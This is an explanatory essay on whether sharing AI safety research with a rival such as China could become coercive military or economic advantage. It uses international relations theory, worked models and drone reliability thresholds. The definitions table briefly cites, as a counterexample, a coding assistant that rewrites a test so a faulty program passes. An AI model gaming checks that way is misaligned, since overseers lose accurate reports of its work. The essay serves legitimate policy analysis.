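# Whether AI safety research can be turned into military or economic power

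## Safety research, rival states and relative gains

AI safety research is technical work to make AI systems fail less often, withstand interference and stay under the control of the people responsible for them. Universities, companies and government institutes do this work and publish much of it. The United States and China build the world's most advanced AI systems and are also military and economic rivals. A large accident in either country could harm the other, so each has a reason to help its rival build safer systems, but each must also consider what else the rival could do with that help.

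Suppose a laboratory in the United States finds a way to make autonomous vehicles and aircraft fail half as often, and researchers at a Chinese university who work on delivery drones ask for the details. The method would mean fewer of those drones fall on people, but Chinese military engineers could also apply it to drones that carry explosives. The laboratory, or the US government if it steps in, must decide whether to share it. One line of argument in international relations theory holds that China's gain should trouble the United States only to the extent that China can turn it into coercive advantage, the ability to extract concessions by force or a credible threat of it. On this view, much depends on convertibility, the degree to which a state can turn a gain in one field, here the safety of AI systems, into military or economic power.

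### What "safety" covers

Several distinct properties go under the name of safety, and a rival would find different uses for each.

| Term | Meaning | Military example | Civilian example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How consistently a system does its task under the conditions its designers had in mind | A surveillance drone that finds the right vehicle on 99 flights out of 100 over familiar terrain | A warehouse robot that picks the right item all day |
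| Robustness | How well a system keeps working under unfamiliar conditions or deliberate interference | A drone that holds its course while the enemy jams its satellite navigation | A driverless car that recognises a stop sign with stickers on it |
| Controllability | The ability of the people in charge to direct, correct, recall or stop a system | A commander can call back a swarm of drones after launch | A grid operator can halt an automatic dispatch system and take over |
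| Alignment | Making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend | A planning assistant works towards the commander's actual aim and does not just maximise the number of targets hit | A coding assistant repairs a faulty program and does not rewrite the test so that the program passes |
| Assurance | Evidence from testing and analysis that a system is fit for a stated use | Trial records that persuade an air force to fly an autonomous aircraft beside crewed ones | Test results that persuade a regulator to admit a diagnostic tool to hospitals |

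A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. A drone that performs well on its home test range may be useless once somebody jams it. Alignment in this sense does not depend on whose intentions the system serves, so a weapon that faithfully carries out an aggressor's plan counts as aligned. Assurance differs from the other properties because it changes only what people are prepared to do with the system, not how the system behaves.

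Failures can also combine. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describe a hypothetical autonomous underwater drone that carries a nuclear warhead and strays into another state's territorial waters. It resembles a real weapon, Russia's Poseidon. Poor reliability or robustness would send such a drone off course, and poor controllability would prevent anyone from bringing it back. Russia's rivals would welcome fixes for both faults, although the fixes would also give Russia a better weapon.

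### Absolute and relative gains

An absolute gain is what a state gets from cooperation, whatever others get. A relative gain is how much more, or less, it gets than its rival does. In the case of the laboratory the United States already has the method, so all it gains by sharing is the accidents that sharing prevents. China gains the same reduction in accidents and the method besides. In invented units:

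- United States: 4 (fewer accidents) = 4
- China: 4 (fewer accidents) + 3 (better systems) = 7

A government that cares only about absolute gains will share, because gaining 4 units is better than gaining nothing. A government that cares about relative gains may turn down the 4 units to avoid ending up 3 behind its rival.

In the 1980s and early 1990s, political scientists argued over which of these governments is more realistic. Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), held that self-interested states can cooperate even though no higher authority enforces their agreements. The main obstacle in Keohane's account is the fear of cheating, which international institutions reduce by supplying information and by leaving states worse off if they break their promises. Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that this left out a second obstacle. A partner that gains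 more from a deal may later be a stronger enemy, so a state may refuse the deal even when it is certain that the partner will keep its word.

Grieco wrote the point as a formula, U = V − k(W − V), in which V is a state's own payoff, W is its partner's payoff and k measures how much the state minds a gap between them. With the figures above, sharing is worth 4 − 3k to the United States, so it should share if k is below 4/3 and refuse if k is higher.

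Keohane later granted that such fears can block cooperation, but only under certain conditions, for instance when a partner could use its advantage to do harm afterwards. Grieco never treated k as fixed. He expected it to be higher between old adversaries, in security matters, and where states can easily convert the payoff into capabilities. The two were therefore closer on this point than the tone of the debate suggests, and much of their remaining disagreement was about how often the dangerous conditions hold. Robert Powell later built a model in which the concern arises only when states would lose little enough by fighting for it to be a real option. For AI safety, this means nobody can settle the laboratory's question by pointing out that China would gain more, because the 3 extra units could be either parcels or missiles that arrive intact.

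### The trade-off, and the argument from seatbelts and brakes

Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania described the dilemma for AI early, in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a CSET policy brief of December 2019. They worried that military powers would rush unsafe or untested systems into service to get ahead of one another, and that different states' deployed systems would interact unpredictably and escalate a crisis that nobody wanted. Collaboration on safety could reduce the risk of accidents and miscalculations, but it could also make machine learning more reliable and so let strategic competitors field military AI "more quickly and effectively".

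The second half of the trade-off assumes that militaries hold a weapon back until it works dependably, so that a method that improves reliability brings forward the date it enters service. If a military will field the weapon regardless, the method still makes it work better and go wrong less often, but does not change the date. Imbrie and Kania wrote that how sensitive different countries are to safety, reliability and assurance when fielding weapons was outside the scope of their paper and deserved further study. Their brief therefore establishes that the trade-off is possible, but not how large it is.

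*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the US policy research organisation RAND, puts more weight on the danger. It argues that sharing the technology of "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously", because people are readier to give an AI system a strategically important role, civilian or military, once it is more robust and controllable. This could harm the United States in three ways. China might become a more formidable competitor. It might give military tasks to systems that are somewhat safer than before but still unreliable, and one of these might cause a crisis. Or it might build AI so deeply into civilian life that an eventual accident had effects beyond its borders.

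RAND adds a separate worry, that safety methods can directly improve what AI systems are able to do:

- Some methods serve either purpose as they stand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a system to produce answers that people rate highly, and the raters can reward liberal values or Communist Party ideology equally well.
- Developers can repurpose others. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also serve to train the model to carry them out.
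- Some safety research yields insights that other people build on. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of AI models, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are no safer but suit developers who are short of advanced chips, as Chinese developers are under US export controls.

In these examples, the research makes the system itself more capable, whereas in the seatbelt argument it makes the owners more willing to use a system that may be no more capable than before. An inspection for hidden capabilities might screen out the first problem but miss the second. RAND recommends cooperation on non-technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting, as the safer course, but acknowledges that some of these could also have the seatbelt effect.

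China may not need the help, however. RAND accepts that China's researchers will probably find most of the same methods in time, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. This argument assumes the United States is ahead. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) agrees that it may be, but considers the lead far from guaranteed and thinks breakthroughs in testing and safety may just as well come from China. If they do, withholding its own research would deprive the United States of whatever China might have shared in return.

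Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would decide case by case. He argues that the United States should want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The percentages are illustrative, and Sheehan gives no procedure for measuring either. His rule also addresses only the first of RAND's mechanisms. A technique that added nothing to capability would pass easily, but it could still be the reason an army decides to field a weapon.

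### Contact between the two governments in late 2026

Official contact on AI safety is recent and still limited. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, describes this as the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI. In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi discussed a regular government dialogue. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and announced a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote the Tsinghua University researcher Sun Chenghao, who thought the proposal could work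 without strategic trust because it only requires both sides to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities.

Within the week, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to the alert channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

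In November the agenda moved closer to research when Bessent said that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips the same week. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

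Unofficial contact goes back further. Scholars and former officials meet in Track II dialogues. R. David Edelman, who discusses these meetings in Brookings' *From Geneva*, has spent seven years in one on AI and national security. Knight and Singer (2026) press the governments to do more, arguing in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* that neither country benefits from a race in which a model from either could cause a catastrophe.

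Most of what the governments have agreed so far involves no transfer of technology. A promise to keep a human involved, or to raise the alarm after an incident, doesn't improve either side's drones, so the problem of relative gains hardly arises. The exchange on testing does raise it, because a detailed enough test for a dangerous ability can help a developer build that ability. Sheehan, who favours such exchanges, suggests that the two sides fall back on broader discussion of testing if the technical details prove too risky.

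### From a research result to coercion

For the American laboratory's method to end as pressure on the United States, it would have to pass through five stages:

1. The laboratory has a research result, in this case a way to make autonomous systems fail half as often.
2. The rival adopts it. Chinese engineers have to learn of the method, reproduce it and build it into systems of their own, and they gain little if they already have something as good.
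3. A fielded system or product follows. An army decides that the improved drone is fit for service, or a company decides that it is fit for sale.
4. The system or product adds to the rival's power. The drones change what the army can do in a war, or the sales enlarge an economy from which the government can pay for arms.
5. The rival uses that power for coercion, and extracts a concession that it could not have extracted before.

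Safety research turns into power only if every stage of the conversion succeeds. The army might never want the Chinese university's drones, and an army with better drones might still be unable to threaten anyone who could retaliate. The safety benefit comes earlier, at the third stage, where accidents become rarer as soon as a safer system replaces a more dangerous one. But if the method brings into service weapons that would otherwise have stayed in testing, accidents may become more frequent at that stage, whether or not China gains any leverage from the weapons.

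## When a relative gain becomes coercive advantage

The debate over relative gains was mostly about the last two of those stages, in which a new system adds to a state's power and the state then uses that power to extract a concession. Grieco's formula, U = V − k(W − V), represents both stages with the single number k, the weight a state puts on a gap in its partner's favour, so k has to account for everything the partner might later do with its larger gain.

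The realist argument included ease of conversion from the start. Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* lists it among the things that raise k and divides it into two parts. The first is how easily a state can turn its payoff into capabilities within the same field, and the second is how easily it can carry those capabilities, and the resulting influence, into other fields. For the American laboratory, the questions are whether a method for safer delivery drones also makes better military drones, and whether better drones would then help China in an unrelated dispute.

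Grieco also expected k to be higher in a state whose own power is in decline, and insisted that it never falls to zero, even between allies, because international politics is too uncertain. He therefore disagrees with anyone who thinks that a gain without military use is harmless. In practice the disagreement is smaller than it looks, since a small positive k seldom stops a deal. Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992) gives the example of a state that expects 25 units for itself and 60 for its partner, and whose k is 0.7. The state values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5 and should accept it, although Grieco's prose describes states as turning down partners who gain more.

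Lieshout also objected that the formula ignores what happens without a deal. If a common enemy would otherwise destroy a state, that state may join an alliance even though it resents that its ally will profit far more. A government that withholds a safety method likewise has to consider the accidents that follow, some of which could harm its own people.

### Powell's two-round game

Grieco wrote the fear of relative gains into what states want. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, asked whether the same behaviour would appear among states that had no such preference. His game runs roughly like this:

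1. There are two states, alike in every respect. Each wants only to make its own total payoff as large as possible.
2. In the first round both decide, at the same moment, how open to leave their markets. Both do well if both trade freely, but each does better still by exploiting a partner that stays open, as in a prisoner's dilemma.
3. Force then becomes an option. A state that came out of the first round ahead has a military edge over the other, but fighting has a cost.
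4. If nobody fights, the states trade for a second round, in which each can punish the other for its conduct in the first.

Suppose first that even a state with a clear advantage would lose more than it gained by fighting. Neither state attacks, so the second round always takes place, and a state that exploited its partner in the first round can expect punishment in the second. If the punishment outweighs the gain from cheating, both states trade freely from the beginning. Each may see that the other would profit financially from cheating, but that profit wouldn't make an attack worthwhile.

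When states lose little by fighting, a state that exploits its partner in the first round can use its lead to win a war before the partner retaliates. Closing a market would not stop an invasion. Each state therefore has more to gain from cheating and more to fear from trusting the other, and cooperation collapses. The states' goals have not changed. Powell's abstract accordingly ties their concern for relative gains to "changes in the constraints facing the states", and treats many of the differences between the two schools as special cases of one model.

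In Powell's game the states are alike, so honest cooperation leaves them level and the danger comes from cheating. Sharing the American laboratory's safety method is a harder case because China may end up ahead even if everybody keeps every promise, and inspections would then find no violation.

Three years later Powell, in *Anarchy in international relations theory* (1994), concluded more broadly that both schools had mistaken an effect for a cause. A state's concern for relative gains follows from its security environment, for instance from whether attack is easier than defence. Researchers may still assume that states have this concern, but they then have to explain how strong it is. The political scientist Steven Miller makes the point more bluntly in a blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025). As Miller sees it, the two camps were arguing about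 which preferences to assume, and evidence can't settle such an argument. Evidence can help to show whether states can fight without heavy losses and whether a particular gain has military uses.

### A worked example

The following example loosely follows Powell's game but is simpler, and all the numbers are invented. States A and B start with 100 units each, which represent both their wealth and their arms. A shares a safety method with B. A gains 5 and B gains 15, so they now hold 105 and 115, or 220 together. What happens next depends on two quantities. The conversion rate, λ, is the share of each gain that becomes military strength. The cost of war, c, is the fraction of the two states' combined wealth and arms that a war would destroy. The winner takes whatever is left.

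- A's arms: a = 100 + 5λ
- B's arms: b = 100 + 15λ
- B's chance of winning: p = b⁴ / (a⁴ + b⁴)
- B's expected payoff from war: 220 × p × (1 − c)
- B's payoff from peace: 115

B gains by attacking only if its expected payoff from war is above 115.

| Conversion rate λ | Arms of A and B | B's chance of winning | B's expected payoff if war destroyed nothing | B gains by attacking if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
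| 0 | 100 and 100 | 50% | 110.0 | never |
| 0.5 | 102.5 and 107.5 | 54.7% | 120.4 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 105 and 115 | 59.0% | 129.8 | 11.4% |

With no conversion, B is richer than A but no stronger, and by fighting it would risk 115 units for an even chance at 220. If either state had a reason to fight, it would be A, which is poorer but equally strong and would gain from a war that destroyed less than about 4.5 percent of the total. B could not expect to gain until λ passed about 0.23, even if the war destroyed nothing.

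B can extract a concession without fighting. If λ is 1 and c is 5 percent, war is worth 123.3 to B, and A can avert it by handing over 8.3 units. A will do so because it expects only 85.7 from a war. But sharing the method gained A only 5 units, so it would have done better to keep the method to itself. If c is 10 percent, the required transfer falls to 1.8 units, and sharing still leaves A 3.2 units better off.

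In Grieco's terms, sharing is worth 5 − 10k to A, so each result corresponds to the k that would give the deal the same value.

| λ | c | What A must concede | A's net gain from sharing | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5% | 8.3 | −3.3 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 10% | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The gap between the two gains is 10 in every row, yet k ranges from 0 to 0.83. This illustrates Powell's 1994 point. The state in the example cares only about what it ends up with, but it behaves as if it minded its rival's gain to exactly the extent that the rival can use that gain against it.

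Two of the assumptions strongly affect the results. One is that A decides how much to give B to keep the peace. If B can make a final demand instead, it can ask for as much as A would give up to avoid a war, which is 19.3 units when c is 5 percent and 23.8 when c is 10 percent. A should then refuse to share in both cases. Sharing no longer benefits A once c falls below about 7.5 percent if A sets the amount, or as soon as B's threat becomes credible, at 11.4 percent, if B does.

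The result also depends on the fourth power in the formula for winning, which turns a modest lead in arms into a considerable lead on the battlefield. If the formula used plain arms instead, B's chance of winning at full conversion would be 115/220, the same as the share of the total it already holds, so war would not benefit B however small c was. With squares, war would benefit B only if c were below about 4 percent. Nobody knows which power, if any, describes a war fought with autonomous weapons. A gain is dangerous only if it converts into arms and a small lead in arms is enough to decide a war.

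### Third countries, trade and rearmament

Duncan Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), accepted that relative gains can block cooperation between two states but found that the effect fades as more states enter. Suppose a deal gives A a gain of 5 and B a gain of 15, and A compares its gain with the average gain of its rivals. If B is the only rival, A is 10 behind. If there is a second rival that gains nothing, the average falls to 7.5 and A is only 2.5 behind. With a third such rival A is level, and with a fourth it is ahead. A state that keeps refusing deals because its partner would gain more may therefore fall behind the states that accept them.

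Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less where the original situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. The laboratory's choice may well not be one, since the United States gains from fewer accidents in China whether or not China offers anything in return. Snidal's finding that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows is less applicable here, because it assumes that a state worries about its rivals more or less equally, and the United States fears no other rival in AI as much as China. He acknowledged that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states dominate.

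The same difficulty affects *Trading with the Enemy* (Liberman 1996), which predicted that fears of relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War. It argued partly that alliances shift in a world of several great powers, so a state can seldom make itself safer by cutting back cooperation with one of the others. That was reasonable in 1996, but it applies poorly to a contest between two leading AI powers. Its argument that economic conflict can itself make a rival more threatening holds up better, and a state should weigh that risk before refusing to cooperate. The worked example assumes that refusal doesn't change B's hostility. If refusal persuaded B that A was preparing for a confrontation, B might put more of its existing 100 units into arms, and A would have given up its 5 units without gaining any security.

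James Morrow's *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?* (1997) makes the simpler point that the disadvantaged state can respond by spending part of its own gain from the exchange on arms. If B puts a tenth of its 15 units into weapons, A can match them with 1.5 of its 5 and keep 3.5. If B converts a share x, A keeps 5 − 15x after matching it, so A is still better off than if it had refused the exchange as long as B converts less than a third. Beyond that, A has to draw on its other resources to match B. An unequal gain becomes a real problem only if it is very unequal or if B is ready to turn most of it into arms.

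Morrow's reply works well for gains in money, because factories and shipyards take time to turn money into weapons and A can see what B is building. It is weaker for software, since better software for drones that B already owns might improve a whole fleet before A noticed. But the American laboratory's method would also be available to the United States armed forces, and earlier, so the United States might already have matched the gain by the time China adopted the method. The worrying military gain is therefore one that a rival can exploit and the sharer cannot.

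James Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models arming and cooperation together. In each period, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help them take territory or deter an attack, and also influence how they settle other disputes in peacetime. The states can tacitly agree to limit their arms, but only to a point, because a state that disarmed too far would tempt the other to arm quickly and strike. Anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, is therefore costly even without war, because both sides keep buying weapons.

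In such a world, Morrow's answer to A is sound, but acting on it costs money. If each shared safety method leads B to arm a little more and A to follow, both may end up poorer with no change in their relative power. The accidents that the method prevents could make that loss worth accepting, but it still belongs in the calculation, and neither Grieco's formula nor the worked example includes it.

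### Threats without war

Most coercion involves no fighting, and a rival with better weapons may get its way in many small disputes without ever planning an attack. But this doesn't justify a general fear of relative gains, because what a state can extract with a threat still depends on what would happen if the threat were carried out.

*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) models how a relative gain becomes coercive advantage. Two states bargain over a territory, of which the first holds a share q. One proposes a new division, and the other accepts it, makes a counter-offer or attacks. If there is a war, the first state wins the whole territory with probability p and suffers losses c₁ from fighting. Setting the value of the territory at 1 and ignoring the states' attitudes to risk, the first state prefers war to the existing division only if p − c₁ is greater than q. If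 both states know all of this, bargaining never breaks down, because the state that a war would leave worse off concedes enough to prevent it. War becomes possible only when states are uncertain how willing the other is to fight.

A rival can win concessions when its share of power exceeds its share of possessions by more than it would lose by fighting. At full conversion, B in the worked example holds 52 percent of the total and would win 59 percent of wars, a gap of 7 points. If B's losses from fighting would exceed 7 percent of the total, A can ignore its threats. A long peace between two rivals doesn't show that a gain was harmless, since the weaker side may have been making concessions throughout. But when war would clearly be too destructive for B to benefit from it, B's better weapons alone give A no reason to concede. Under uncertainty, A might still concede to a rival that is bluffing.

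A concession may also enable further demands. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* studies disputes in which the territory a state gains today improves its military odds tomorrow. In the case where λ is 1 and c is 10 percent, A hands over 1.8 units to keep the peace. If those units are arms, or become arms at once, B now has 116.8 to A's 103.2. War is then worth 123.1 to B, so it can demand another 6.3. If A agrees, it will have given up 8.1 for a gain of 5, and B may demand more. The earlier conclusion that A should still share when c is 10 percent holds only if A concedes something with little military value of its own, such as a tariff cut or a fishing right.

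### An unknown conversion rate

A second objection is harder to answer. The decision to share research comes years before anyone converts it into power, and nobody can foresee what the rivalry will look like by then. A technique with no evident military use in 2026 might make a weapon practical in 2035. Grieco's claim that k is always above zero rests on this kind of uncertainty.

When A is unsure whether λ is high, the size of the worst case matters as much as its probability. Suppose A expects either a future in which it never has to concede anything or a bad one in which λ is 1, c is 5 percent, and it must give up 8.3 units. A then gains on average from sharing as long as it puts the chance of the bad future below about 60 percent. That limit drops to 26 percent if B can dictate terms in the bad future and take 19.3 units, and to just under 5 percent if A would lose everything it has.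 A government can therefore reasonably hold back a method that it believes has a small chance of contributing to its own destruction, but a small chance is not reason enough if the worst it expects is some lost ground in a trade dispute.

This sum should include only the losses that sharing would cause. If China would eventually find the method on its own, as RAND thinks likely for most methods, refusing to share would only delay the bad future. But sharing is hard to reverse. Powell, Liberman and Morrow were writing largely about trade, which a state can cut off when its partner becomes threatening, whereas nobody can take back a published method. A can withhold the next method, which gives it some leverage over B, though less than the punishment in Powell's second round. Where the conversion rate is uncertain and later methods build on earlier ones, A has a reason to share them in stages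 and watch what B does with them.

### Nuclear weapons and the cost of fighting

Between the United States and China, the risk of nuclear war has the largest influence on c. In the worked example, B cannot gain from war once c reaches 11.4 percent. A conventional war that itself destroyed nothing would reach that level if it carried a one-in-seven chance of a nuclear exchange that would destroy 80 percent of what the two states own. The expected destruction would be 80/7, or about 11.4 percent, so the nuclear risk alone would remove B's reason to attack, even if B had turned its entire gain into arms.

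Fearon applies the argument to advanced AI in a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but Fearon uses the term for everything from present systems to superintelligence. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on the size of its forces relative to its enemy's, and therefore on its economy. That dependence ends once a state can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it fairly secure against invasion, and American superiority has not persuaded its government to give them up. Fearon concludes that even massive economic growth from AGI would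 give a state no meaningful advantage over a nuclear-armed adversary, meaning the ability to take its territory.

If so, the last of the five stages, from power to coercion, mostly fails where the stakes are highest. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of escalation, and the side that cares more about the issue may outbid the stronger one. The bidding can go very high over a vital interest, but over what he calls marginal territory, both sides may doubt that anybody would escalate, and conventional strength matters again. His example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which AI that finds targets faster and more accurately could help China disable American forces in the opening stages. He guesses that such improvements will favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground, but a method that made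 autonomous weapons fail half as often could still matter in a conflict over such territory. The prize would be far smaller than the 220 units of the worked example, and so would the concession.

Advanced AI could bring c down again for the central contest too, but only if it let a state destroy its enemy's nuclear forces before they were used, or stop nearly all of them on the way. Fearon thinks neither is likely, and his reasons don't depend on AI staying weak. A disarming strike has to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at the same time. This takes thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions, so the attacker couldn't reliably estimate its chances. The defender can add decoys, move its forces at random or, as one of Fearon's colleagues suggested to him, put missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of anti-submarine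 forces. Missile defences would face similar countermeasures, and a state could still smuggle a bomb in by sea or land.

Safety research that improves reliability works directly on one of the obstacles that Fearon describes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a disarming strike consisted of 1,000 independent steps and that each worked 99.9 percent of the time. The whole strike would succeed 37 percent of the time. Halving the failure rate of every step, as the American laboratory's method might, would raise that figure to 61 percent, and cutting the failure rate to a tenth of its original level would raise it to 90 percent. Reliability research does much less about the other obstacles, because a perfectly reliable missile aimed at a decoy would still miss the submarine, and laboratory testing would not tell a government how its enemy had hidden its weapons.

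Governments' beliefs about such a strike may matter before anyone can carry it out. Two other contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues stress this. Karl Mueller argues that fear of a rival approaching a disarming capability could provoke a preventive attack even if the capability is a fantasy, and Miles Brundage warns that a state in that position might feel it had to strike first. Fearon considers a premeditated first strike improbable and worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. He expects that a government that doubts its ability to retaliate can protect that ability by dispersing and hiding more of its weapons, although the resulting arms race would be expensive and have its own dangers.

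## How reliability research affects which AI weapons are used

Drones built with the American laboratory's method could influence a crisis over Taiwan or elsewhere only after the Chinese military put them into service. Engineers would have to build the method into a drone and lower its failure rate. Test teams would then collect evidence that the rate was low enough, a senior official would approve the weapon, and the army would buy it in large numbers. The method could improve drones that the army would have used anyway, or bring into use drones that it would otherwise have kept in testing.

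### More successful missions from the same drones

Suppose an army sends out 1,000 attack drones and half complete their missions. If the laboratory's method halves the failure rate, 750 succeed, which would previously have taken 1,500 drones. The size of this gradual effect depends on how often the drones failed before.

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | 1,000 improved drones do the work of |
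|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 3,000 old ones |
| 50% | 25% | 1,500 |
| 20% | 10% | 1,125 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 1,026 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 1,003 |

An army can make up for unreliable drones by buying more of them. Raising the success rate from 50 to 75 percent lets 1,000 drones achieve as many successes as 1,500 did before. At a hypothetical price of $2,000 per drone, that saves $1 million. A rival can cancel the advantage by spending the same amount on more drones of its own. The advantage is harder to match when the army is short of something that money can't quickly buy, such as trained operators or time in the first hours of a war.

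### The fielding threshold

Suppose a force will use autonomous drones only if they malfunction on fewer than one mission in 1,000. This limit is its fielding threshold. Reducing the malfunction rate from one mission in 200 to one in 2,000 would take the force from fielding none of its drones to fielding all of them, even though the share of missions without a malfunction would rise only from 99.5 to 99.95 percent.

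The failures in this example differ in kind from those in the table. An army may tolerate many drones that miss their targets but hardly any that attack its own troops, because a miss wastes one drone while an attack on its own side does far more harm. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, makes a similar distinction. Its definition of failure includes jamming, software errors and operator mistakes, but it defines "minimizing" failure as reducing unintended engagements (the use of force against people or objects that nobody meant to attack) to an acceptable level. A method that helped drones find the right target more often, but did not make them attack the wrong one less often, would therefore have the gradual effect without crossing the threshold.

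Such a threshold might come from weighing the value of a successful mission, v, against the harm done by a malfunction, h. Suppose that every mission ends in either success or a malfunction, and that the malfunction rate is f. Using the drone is worthwhile if (1 − f)v is greater than fh, which means that f must be below v/(v + h). If a malfunction does 999 times as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is one in 1,000. In a war that the army might lose, a success could be worth ten times as much, which would raise the threshold to about one in 100. The army would then use the drone that malfunctions once in 200 missions, even if researchers had done nothing to make it more reliable.

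Halving the malfunction rate brings a drone under the one-in-1,000 threshold only if the rate was already between one in 500 and one in 1,000. A drone that starts at one in 200 needs three halvings, to one in 400, one in 800 and one in 1,600. If each method halves the rate, a state that shares its methods in stages and watches what its rival does with them would see no new drones after the first two methods and the whole fleet after the third. It would need to know the rival's test results to get any warning.

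### Evidence that a weapon is good enough

An army has to estimate its drones' malfunction rate from trials. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent and realistic missions without a malfunction. A drone whose true rate is one in 2,000 would pass that test only 22 percent of the time. Testers could instead run about 7,750 missions and allow up to three malfunctions, but the same drone would still fail the test more than half the time. To pass the 3,000-mission test about three times in four, a drone would need a true rate of one in 10,000.

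A method that lowers a weapon's failure rate may therefore not affect whether the weapon is used until someone can prove the improvement. Research on assurance can supply that proof, so it can bring weapons into service without improving them. For example, if a simulator predicted real flights accurately enough to replace most of the 3,000 flights, an army might discover that a drone it had kept in testing for years was already reliable enough to use. It might also discover that a drone already in service was less reliable than anyone had thought, and withdraw it.

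Safety engineers often express their requirements in steps too. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) reproduces a standard scale of four safety integrity levels, which rate systems by how often they fail when called upon. The lowest level allows a failure rate between 1 and 10 percent, and each higher level divides both limits by ten. Halving a system's failure rate moves it up a level if the rate falls from 1.5 to 0.75 percent, but not if it falls from 8 to 4 percent. If failure rates are spread evenly across each tenfold range on a logarithmic scale, halving them would move about three in ten systems up a level.

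### The American approval rules

If poor reliability keeps AI weapons from being used, the Pentagon's approval rules, set out in Directive 3000.09, should reflect that. In June 2026 Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. This section describes the January 2023 version, parts of which an update may replace.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must undergo realistic testing against adversaries who adapt their countermeasures. Most weapons that select their own targets also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before fielding. In the first review the officials check that there are plans to establish the weapon's reliability.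 In the second they check the following, among other things:

- Testers have assessed reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action.
- Engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct behaviour that nobody intended.
- Operators understand the weapon and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
- Commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.
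- Lawyers have completed a legal review.

Reliability is therefore a formal condition for using these weapons, but a weapon that never malfunctioned could still fail on one of the other points. A new method may also cause delay, because the officials have to review the weapon again if the method changes its algorithms so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them.

The directive calls for a standard that fits the possible consequences of an unintended attack, but does not give a maximum failure rate. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when the military need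 is urgent, which broadly fits the calculation above. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the revision had made a vague process workable without placing major new limits on autonomous weapons.

Michael Horowitz, who led that revision for the Biden administration, told NOTUS that the new update did not worry him much because he still expects the military to put reliability first (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Armies have their own reasons to be careful, since an unreliable weapon often endangers the soldiers beside it first.

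Some weapons in service suggest that armies hold back from using full autonomy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The article attributes such restraint partly to remaining technical weaknesses and partly to law and policy. The basic ability is not new, since Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radars without an operator since the early 1990s.

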